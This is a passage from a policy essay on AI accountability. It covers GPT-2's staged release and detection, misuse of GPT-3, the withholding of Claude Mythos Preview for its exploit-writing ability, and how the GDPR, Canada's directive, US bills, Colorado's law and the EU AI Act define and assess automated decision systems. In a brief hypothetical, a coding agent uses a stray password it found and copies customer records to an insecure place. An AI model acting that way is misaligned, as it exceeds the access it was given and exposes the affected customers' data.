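OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the text it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought detection would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate to work, which in this example would reduce the number of wrongly flagged posts to 990. Forgers could also make detection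 harder by fine-tuning the model, meaning training it further on a particular kind of text. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76 per cent.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and the resulting propaganda mostly matched the intended ideology. OpenAI released the largest version anyway. It had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2, but had seen no one build anything. It conceded that it could not see what governments were doing. OpenAI also argued that the largest version's output was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. This argument is dangerous as a general rule, because a developer that compares each model only with the last can approve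 many small increases in risk without asking whether the total is acceptable.

OpenAI explained its decision at length, which met half of Bovens's definition of accountability, but the forum meant to judge that explanation was weaker. OpenAI's standard contract required partners to show it any manuscript 30 days before submission and to get its written approval before publishing, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was very limited. Nobody outside the company could have stopped the release or ordered an earlier one.

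### Hype, openness and copying

Many language researchers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. In a post that Zeus News carried, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called GPT-2 good but ordinary work, the sort of advance that any of dozens of laboratories might make within a month or two, so he could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. He accepted that such models posed some risk and that OpenAI might be sincere, but thought a press campaign was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

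Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that the model contained no real algorithmic advance but thought the critics had missed the point. He argued that the hard part of a technology is usually showing that something can be done, and said every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed to a test in which a model must predict a word from a long passage. A lower score means the model gave the correct word a higher probability. The previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between one and two. Later events supported Howard and Zelikman, since GPT-3 used much the same method with far more data and computing power.

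In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang objected to withholding the model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about them does not protect anyone, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang also argued that researchers need published models to check one another's claims and build on them. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

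Zelikman answered him in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), arguing that people mostly use pictures to back up what they say in words, so losing trust in words would do more damage than losing trust in pictures. A reader who knows that a forum is full of machine-written posts still cannot tell which ones. The obvious remedy is to make every user prove their identity, but that would end anonymity online. Zelikman seems to have made the stronger case. He did accept that non-profit institutions should get the model under contract for specific research.

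The objection that GPT-2 was easy to copy was harder to answer. Howard estimated the cost of copying it from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. A foreign government trying to sway an election could easily afford that, but many of the people trying to expose it could not. Withholding the model would give everyone a couple of months to prepare but leave them with fewer tools. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

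Two master's students at Brown University soon showed that his estimate was about right. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) described a copy of the largest version that used about $50,000 of cloud computing and performed similarly on most tests. The students, who had not worked on language models before, published the copy in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In 2023 people were still downloading the dataset they had to build for it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

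Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, also made a copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he decided not to publish. He admitted in his *Addendum* that the copy was much worse than GPT-2, scoring 109 on a test where GPT-2 had scored 8.6 (lower is better), although he had used at least as much hardware. Copying a model evidently took some skill as well as money, and a laboratory could persuade some people to wait. But a single refusal ended the delay after about six months.

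### Why the proposals had no rule for this choice

None of the accountability proposals gave OpenAI guidance on whether to release GPT-2. They were written for systems like the bank's loan scorer, with an applicant, a purpose and an organisation that uses the score. GPT-2 had no applicants, so no one could demand an explanation of a decision or appeal against it. OpenAI had not built the model for any particular job, so its errors could not be measured in an intended use. In February 2019 there was also no deployer to name a responsible person or hear complaints. The people at risk were those who might later read a forged article, probably without learning who had made it or with which model.

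The FAT/ML social impact statement came closest to addressing the decision to release a model, because it applied to anyone who creates an algorithm and began at the design stage. Its questions about data and bias would have been relevant to GPT-2. But it was a plan for launching a system responsibly, and didn't help OpenAI decide whether to launch one at all. The FAT/ML principle of auditability, under which creators should let third parties probe their algorithms, was even a reason to publish. Someone who applied the FAT/ML principles faithfully could easily have agreed with Zhang that OpenAI should release the model. The ACM's statement was no more help, because it held institutions responsible for decisions made by their algorithms, and GPT-2 did not make decisions.

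Advice on whether to release a model came mainly from people who worked on misuse. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the *Malicious Use* report, had since joined OpenAI and was closely involved in the decision. But even that report did not specify how much evidence of danger justifies withholding a model or how much reassurance justifies releasing it. After nine months of staged release, Solaiman and colleagues still saw "an urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks".

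Others suggested ways to take part of the decision out of the developer's hands. Zelikman wanted companies to be held formally accountable for harm they cause by releasing AI negligently. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on general-purpose models, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then not have to fear losing access over an unflattering finding. Such a board would have been much better than letting OpenAI pick its own partners for GPT-2, but it was proposed two years after that model's release.

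### Impact statements in 2020

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Tom Brown and colleagues, 2020) reported that people asked to tell the model's short news articles from human ones were right about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, has a section on misuse, bias and energy use. It adds fraudulent student essays to the misuses feared in 2019 and reports that OpenAI had found no successful misuse of GPT-2. In a test of 388 occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83 per cent of them. The paper also estimates that generating a hundred pages of text took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, so most of the energy went into training. These measurements are useful, but the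 paper does not say what result would have led OpenAI to withhold the model.

OpenAI again withheld the full model, but this time it sold access. From June 2020 selected customers could send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers and get text back, which let the company limit their use, watch for abuse and revoke access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) admits that the company at first saw GPT-3 as an internal research project, and so filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it might have.

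In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering ethics and possible consequences for society. Researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no such consequences. The organisers later reported that about nine per cent of submissions had no statement and that most of the others were rather vague. Out of more than 9,000 submissions, they sent thirteen for ethical review and rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

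Unlike the FAT/ML statement, the impact statement had a forum with some power, since the conference organisers could reject a paper. But by the time they review a paper, the work is finished and often already online. The GPT-3 paper won one of the conference's best-paper awards in December 2020, but it had been public since May, and OpenAI had been giving customers access to the model for six months. Impact statements may have made researchers think harder about consequences, but they could not control the release of a model.

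### What people did with GPT-3

By March 2022, OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material, often under false identities. Some other kinds of misuse, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, were more common than it had expected.

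As a precaution, OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce, because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that such caps made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading material could be the greater risk.

The 2019 forecast was better than this suggests, because spam was on the original list. OpenAI misjudged which misuses would be common more than which were possible. Its figures also cover only the people it caught. A competent state operation would try to look like an ordinary customer, or run a downloaded model out of OpenAI's sight, so influence operations may have been more common than its figures show. OpenAI could compile even this partial record only because GPT-3 ran on its own servers. Nobody can compile one for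 GPT-2, which anyone can run on a private computer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Since 2023 the leading developers have adopted safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. This partly answers the call for a decision-making framework, because the decision now depends on tests of what a model can do. In 2019 OpenAI had mostly used a model's size as a stand-in for its capabilities. But the developer still writes the thresholds and usually runs most of the tests.

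Anthropic made the most prominent decision of this kind on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes the accompanying Project Glasswing as a "differential access program". The project gave selected organisations early access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

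Claude Mythos Preview immediately drew the old complaint about hype. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who objected that Anthropic was praising a model that outsiders could not evaluate. But the British government's AI Security Institute did evaluate it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

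In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assessed all the public evidence the group could find. Epoch AI distinguished two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one scale. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

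The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise may reflect how much people spent on looking. The start-up AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

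This supports Anthropic's caution about exploits, where the jump was large. It also suggests that defenders could have found many of the flaws earlier with older models, if someone had paid for the search. An exploit is closer to what Zhang calls a destructive technology than to a deceptive one, because a hospital's computers are no safer when its staff know that exploits exist. The case for withholding Mythos Preview was therefore stronger than the case for withholding GPT-2.

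On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could thus offer the model to everyone while withholding some of its abilities. This approach works only while the model stays on servers the developer controls.

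### What a delay can buy

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor their use nor take the model back. In 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed models. If the gap in hacking ability is six months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in April would be available for download in October. Open-weight models might take longer to match a model as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview.

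Withholding a model postpones misuse until someone else publishes one that is as good. The delay is worthwhile if people can finish something useful in the meantime, which they mostly could not do with GPT-2. Researchers learned much about how readers react to machine-written text, but detectors of such text never became accurate enough to rely on, and there is no obvious point at which the public has become sceptical enough.

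This approach works better for software flaws. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, no later model can exploit the flaw, whoever publishes the model. But many customers install updates late, and an update can show attackers where the flaw was. Organisations outside the programme also start later, which is the worry Howard raised about small defenders. Epoch AI expected wide access to such abilities to force everyone to repair software much faster.

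Competition probably limits how long a company will withhold a model, since it earns little from the model while rivals sell theirs. The public waited nearly nine months for the full GPT-2, which OpenAI gave away, and nine weeks for a model of Mythos Preview's class, which Anthropic sells.

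## The automated decision as the thing to be regulated

GPT-2 fell outside the accountability proposals because it made no decisions about anyone. Lawmakers and officials who wrote rules for algorithms in those years also started from automated decisions, but they had to define exactly which software the rules covered.

### Four definitions

In the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that each public agency write its own definition of an automated decision system, publish it even if the agency believed it had no such systems, and revise it as new kinds of software appeared. Their sample definition for a school authority covers "systems, tools, or statistical models" that evaluate an individual teacher, and the one for a criminal justice agency covers those that evaluate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They noted that wording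 about individuals would miss policing software that predicts crime by area without profiling anyone, so a police force would need a definition that includes tools for deciding where to send officers.

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, a bill that Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced in Congress that April, defined an automated decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers". The process could use machine learning, statistics or any other data processing. Companies would have had to assess only their "high-risk" systems, such as those with a significant risk of producing biased decisions. When he introduced the bill, Wyden (2019) spoke of algorithms that determine whether Americans get a job, get a mortgage or go to jail.

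Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legally authorised decisions and explicit consent. The word "solely" makes this the narrowest of the four definitions, but the EU's Court of Justice widened it in December 2023. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on the score.

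Canada chose the widest wording, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* still defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive applies when a federal department uses such technology for an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply, according to *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Fekete and Ip, 2019). A Washington State bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1655*, distinguished more sharply between assisting and replacing officials, with one term for systems that make final decisions and another for systems that inform the official who does.

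The American, European and Canadian texts all combine a description of software with a condition that the decision must meet. In the American and Canadian texts, that condition mostly determines what is covered. Without it, Canada's definition would include a pocket calculator, because a calculator assists its user's judgement.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) argued that only the filter was worth keeping, and that if a decision carries a high risk of harm, it should not matter whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Robodebt gives this some support, since averaging people's income would have been just as wrong if officials had done it by hand. But they could not have done it to hundreds of thousands of people with so few staff. An error in software affects everyone whose case the software processes, which is a fair reason to examine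 software more closely than a single loan officer.

### The spell-checker

Reisman and colleagues used a spell-checker as an example of what the definition should exclude. A public servant might run one on her notes from a meeting where her agency made key decisions. The software is automated and the document concerns decisions, but they thought the agency should not have to assess the spell-checker. A definition that included it would burden agencies with disclosing software that nobody was worried about.

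That was sensible in 2018, when a spell-checker could not affect what the agency decided. By 2026 the word processor can draft the decision. Suppose a benefits officer opens a claimant's file and asks the built-in assistant for a decision letter. The model reads forty pages, picks out three facts that count against the claimant, cites a regulation and writes a polite refusal. The officer reads the letter, finds it convincing and signs it. Legally the decision is hers, but the model selected the evidence and supplied the reasons, and reaching a different answer would have taken her much more work.

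The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that summarise a client's information for an officer deciding on eligibility, even though the officer makes the final decision. It excludes using generative AI to summarise a news article for colleagues or to draft documents that affect nobody's rights. Because scope depends on how the assistant is used, the same assistant may move in and out of scope several times a day, and a department can tell which uses are covered only if it knows what its staff are asking the assistant to do.

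Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), approved on 14 May, draws the line elsewhere. It exempts spell-checking by name, along with calculators, firewalls and any tool used solely to summarise, translate or draft information for human review. The refusal letter might qualify as drafting, but a letter that refuses a claim is also a recommendation, and the act covers recommendations that affect the outcome. The drafters did notice that adding a language model changes familiar office software. They exempted spreadsheets only if these contain no machine learning, but put no such condition on spell-checking.

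Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision is not solely automated if an officer weighs the file herself before signing, but it probably is if she signs whatever an AI assistant produces.

AI Now's instruction to keep revising the definition was the best safeguard against this kind of change. But AI Now's process was meant to start before an agency acquired a system, and a routine update can add a drafting assistant to software the agency bought years ago.

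Very simple software is hard to classify too. Canada's guide excludes systems that automate calculations or apply clear criteria set out in law, such as a minimum age of 18. Robodebt automated a calculation, so a department running a similar scheme could argue that the directive did not apply. The argument should fail, because no law required the Australian department to assume a steady income, and the averaging replaced enquiries that an officer would otherwise have made. But the officials who wanted the scheme would be the first to judge the argument.

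### Three assumptions behind the definitions

Regulating the automated decision makes sense if three things are true:

1. Algorithmic systems do their harm through decisions about identifiable people.
2. Somebody knows what a system is for before anyone uses it.
3. The organisation that uses the system controls how it behaves.

If these three assumptions hold, a rule that makes the user examine each system against its known purpose will find most of the harm. They are more or less true of a loan model that a bank builds for itself. The third was already weaker where an organisation bought its software. For example, the Wisconsin judge who sentenced Paul Zilly could not read or change Northpointe's formula.

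The first assumption fails for the coding agent. If the agent uses the stray password and copies customer records to somewhere insecure, identifiable people are harmed, but nobody has decided anything about them. Even if using the password counts as a decision, it is a decision about a file, and the definitions require a decision about a person. When a criminal uses the same model to shut down a payments service, the victims may be everyone who tried to pay for something that day.

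The 2019 bill would have offered some protection against the agent despite its central definition, through data security rules that its sponsors had not written with agents in mind. These rules, in the bill's second half, would have made companies evaluate how their information systems protect personal data, whether or not those systems made decisions. A software company that did this properly might have found the password before the agent did.

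The second assumption also fails. The engineer gave the agent its purpose only a few minutes before it started. An assessment made before then could have covered coding in general, but not this task with these files and this password.

The third assumption is half true. The software company can't correct the model's habits, but it controls which files the agent can open and which commands it can run. With tighter permissions, the agent would never have seen the password. The developer controls the rest, including whether the model refuses to help the criminal. Regulation would therefore have to bind both the deployer and the developer to cover careless permissions as well as the model's behavior.

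### When a general-purpose model decides about people

Defenders of the older approach reasonably reply that a broad definition still applies to a general-purpose model whenever someone uses it to make decisions about people. If a bank replaces its purpose-built scorer with a general-purpose model to rate applicants, it is still running an automated decision system. The definitions did not depend on a particular technique, so nobody had to amend the core definition when language models arrived. Canada's guide lists generative AI beside simple rules and regression.

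The table applies four of the texts to three uses, ignoring the question of which organisations each text binds.

| Text | Assistant drafts a benefit refusal | General-purpose model scores loan applicants | Coding agent uses a stray password |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the officer's review is a formality | Yes, if the bank relies heavily on the score | No |
| US bill of 2019 | Yes | Yes | No |
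| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado's act of 2026 | Arguable | Yes | No |

People will still need protection from bad credit decisions, and the 2019 definitions give a regulator a workable way to identify them. But the duty arises separately in each place where someone uses the model. If a thousand banks use a model that marks down applicants with foreign names, each bank would have to discover the problem separately, and none of them could fix the model.

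Later versions of the American bill tried to deal with this. By the time of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, the bill separated the software from the "augmented critical decision process" that uses it. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* defines an automated decision system as almost any computation whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", with no mention of consumers. A company would have to assess such a system if it "reasonably expects" large customers to use it for critical decisions, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to banks could hardly claim that the bill did not cover it. The bill also lets a company record that it could not complete part of an assessment because it did not know how its customers were using the system. A developer whose model has thousands of business customers might leave most of the assessment incomplete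 for this reason.

None of these changes helps with the last column. The 2025 definition of the software is wide enough to include the coding agent, but the duties apply only when there is a critical decision, which has to affect a consumer's access to something or its cost. Removing that filter would bring in every spell-checker along with the agent, so a law needs a different filter to cover the agent sensibly.

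### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU later added a different filter, but only after its legislators had built a law around known uses. The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed rules for high-risk AI. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it was in a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A faulty hospital appointment system would meet the first condition but not the second. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector. The White Paper proposed assigning each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, and said that developers might have limited control once a system was in use.

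In April 2021 the Commission turned this into a proposal for a regulation, modelled on EU product safety law. The proposal centred on a system's intended purpose, which was the use the provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If an annex listed that purpose as high-risk, as it did for evaluating people's creditworthiness, the system had to meet the high-risk requirements. Anyone who later changed the purpose took on the provider's duties.

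This works well for the loan model, because a bank that buys credit-scoring software knows what the seller intends it for. A general-purpose model has no stated purpose to check against the list. The proposal did not mention general-purpose models, although OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for ten months. The Commission's definition of AI included software that generates "content", so the drafters knew that such systems existed, but the proposal had no separate rule for them.

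Governments noticed the gap before the public did. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, suggested that placing a general-purpose system on the market should not by itself bring it under the law. A year later, a week after ChatGPT came out, the Council reversed this and wanted some of the requirements for high-risk systems to apply to general-purpose ones. The European Parliament adopted its own rules for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models, but they lost most of the argument in December.

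The result was an extra chapter in the final AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, four years after the White Paper. With some exceptions for open models, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give information about it to the companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply whatever the model's stated purpose and whether or not it makes decisions about people, so they can cover the model behind the coding agent.

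The older structure still governs particular uses, sometimes awkwardly. Suppose a developer's instructions forbid using its chatbot for credit scoring, and a bank does so anyway. The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for training data it has never seen. The developer must normally help the bank, but not if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The bank can still ask for the more limited documentation that the general-purpose chapter requires.

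Under Colorado's act, much also depends on how a developer words its advertising, contracts and usage policy. A developer is liable for discrimination only when a deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. A chatbot is exempt if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids them. A bank that sets up the chatbot to judge applicants loses that exemption, but the developer is probably not liable. This is partly fair, because a company should not be held responsible for every foolish use of its product, but forbidding a task does not make a general-purpose model any less able to do it.

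### Company size and computing power

The 2019 bill covered any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction that had average annual receipts above $50 million over three years, or that held personal information on more than a million consumers or a million consumer devices. A small app maker that held personal information on two million users would therefore have been included. The bill also covered data brokers of any size.

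These tests exempt small businesses and focus the bill on companies that can affect many people. They depend little on what a model can do. The bill would have covered a supermarket chain with a loyalty card, but probably not OpenAI, which was a non-profit with no consumer products when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019.

Later rules measure the model, by counting the arithmetic operations that went into training it. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

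*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to adjust the model afterwards. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly thirty times as many as GPT-3's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

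The measure has real advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it is hard to dispute, and it needs no guess about what customers will do. It is also only a substitute for what legislators care about, and it misses a good deal:

- Efficient training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it a month later came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming.
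- Effort after training. A model often does better if it can reason for longer before answering or use more tools, and neither adds to the training total.
- Specialised models. A model of biological sequences can be dangerous at a much smaller size, which is why Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for such models.
- Ordinary software. Fitting a simple loan model to 100,000 past borrowers, with 50 facts about each and 100 passes over the data, takes about two billion operations.

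A compute threshold cannot replace the older definitions, because it would not cover Robodebt, which used no training compute. The 2019 size tests would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model, so they are not a substitute for a compute threshold.

Legislators have begun to combine the two. California's law on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, ten times the revenue threshold in the 2019 bill. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below its compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as the model's test results and whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. Regulators could use this power to cover a future model like DeepSeek's, if they notice it in time.

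### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The AI Act applies in stages, and a 2026 amendment rescheduled some of them. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Most of the examples come from the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

- February 2025: bans on eight practices, such as social scoring.
- August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models.
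- August 2026: most other rules, along with enforcement, including fines for developers of general-purpose models.
- December 2026: a ninth ban, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Some older generative systems must also meet a transparency rule from this date.
- December 2027: duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and sorting CVs.
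- August 2028: duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots.

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but they were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose models and relied instead on a code of practice, which does not give companies a presumption of compliance.

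In December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the bank's loan model, the kind of system the debate began with. The chapter on general-purpose models, which was not in the original proposal, is in force. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased about the delay. Since August, though, banks have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Loan applicants still have their rights under the GDPR.

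Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said the EU had mainly given itself more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment should have corrected this. The delay was defensible, because it is hard to prepare for requirements whose details nobody has written. But someone refused a loan in 2027 will have no more protection from the AI Act than someone refused one in 2020, when the White Paper came out.

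### Congress and Colorado

The 2019 bill died in the Senate's commerce committee. Wyden introduced the latest version in June 2025, and it went to the same committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Colorado did pass a law, the AI Act of May 2024, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. The original was never implemented, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. A Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the original Act after the legislature had replaced it, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

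Colorado's replacement law is narrower, drops the general duty of care and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Deployers must tell people when software materially influences a decision about their job, home, loan, insurance or benefits. After an unfavourable outcome, they must offer a way to correct the data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A hiring tool that assists a company's recruiters in both states could therefore fall under Colorado's rules but not California's.

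The reach of Colorado's act will depend on the words "materially influence", which the attorney general can clarify by regulation. In October 2026 the rules were still in draft, and the US Chamber of Commerce was asking for a narrower test of material influence and at least another twelve months. Crenshaw (2026) also complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them or making the promise binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules.

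Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and a company will usually get sixty days to fix a violation unless it broke them knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

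## Impact assessment and when the duty begins

Most of the accountability proposals called for an impact assessment once a system met their definition. An impact assessment is a structured study of a system's likely effects, which an organisation normally makes before putting the system to use. By 2026 the leading AI developers were writing assessments before releasing models, and several governments required them to. But these assessments cover different dangers from those in the proposals, and the public has much less say in them.

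### AI Now's process

Reisman and colleagues took their idea from environmental law. A US federal agency that plans a major project, such as a highway, must first study what the project would do to its surroundings and let the public comment. They wanted public agencies to treat software in the same way. Suppose a city's welfare department wants to buy a program that flags applications for possible fraud. It would go through six steps:

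1. Public notice. The department publishes its definition of an automated decision system. It then describes the program's purpose and reach, the rules for staff who use it and the timetable.
2. Self-assessment. The department looks for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, talks to those communities, and explains how it would deal with any problems. It writes a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else.
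3. Outside research. The department publishes a plan for letting researchers examine the program soon after it goes into use, for example within six months.
4. Comment. Anyone can respond to these documents, and researchers can ask to review the program before it starts.
5. Challenge. If the department has concealed a system, overlooked an important harm or let the seller keep too much secret, people can go to an oversight body or a court to prevent the program's use.
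6. Renewal. The department repeats the process on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge.

The first three steps come before the agency makes its final decision, when it has the most bargaining power. It can require a seller that wants the contract to give up claims to secrecy over test results. The process also covers software that an agency gets for free. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had given the New Orleans police its software for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

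Reisman and colleagues included the right to challenge because they feared that agencies would otherwise treat the assessment as a formality. A 2019 bill in the Washington State Legislature, which did not pass, was stricter. It would have required an agency to publish its report and accept comments for at least thirty days, after which the state's chief privacy officer would have decided whether the agency could use the system.

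Canada put an assessment into force under the directive that also defined automated decision systems. A federal department answers a long questionnaire about its project and publishes the result. The answers produce a score, which places the project at one of four levels, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. Good safeguards can lower the score by 15 per cent. Level three begins just above 50 per cent of the maximum score, so a project that scores 54 per cent would start there and drop to level two after the reduction. A department can therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision through its own answers, although the requirements for each level are fixed in advance.

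### The 2019 bill and Tutt's agency

The US bill of 2019 would have required companies to assess new high-risk systems "prior to implementation" and existing ones as often as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought necessary. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019) in *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a company would have had to examine a system and its training data for effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. It would also have had to describe how long it kept personal data, and how far consumers could see the results and correct or object to them. The U.S. Congress summary of the House version also lists a comparison of costs and benefits and an account of the steps taken to reduce risks.

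A company had to deal with the problems it found, and the FTC or a state attorney general could sue if it did not. But it had to consult outsiders only "if reasonably possible", and it could decide whether to publish anything. A company could therefore find that its hiring tool marked down women and fix the tool without telling the women it had already rejected.

The Center for Data Innovation thought even this went too far. It wanted assessments to be voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that did them. If the FTC found that an algorithm had harmed consumers, it would presume that a company that had done a proper assessment had meant no harm, and might give it 30 or 60 days to fix the system. This would have encouraged honest companies to look for problems, but the companies with the most to hide could have declined to take part.

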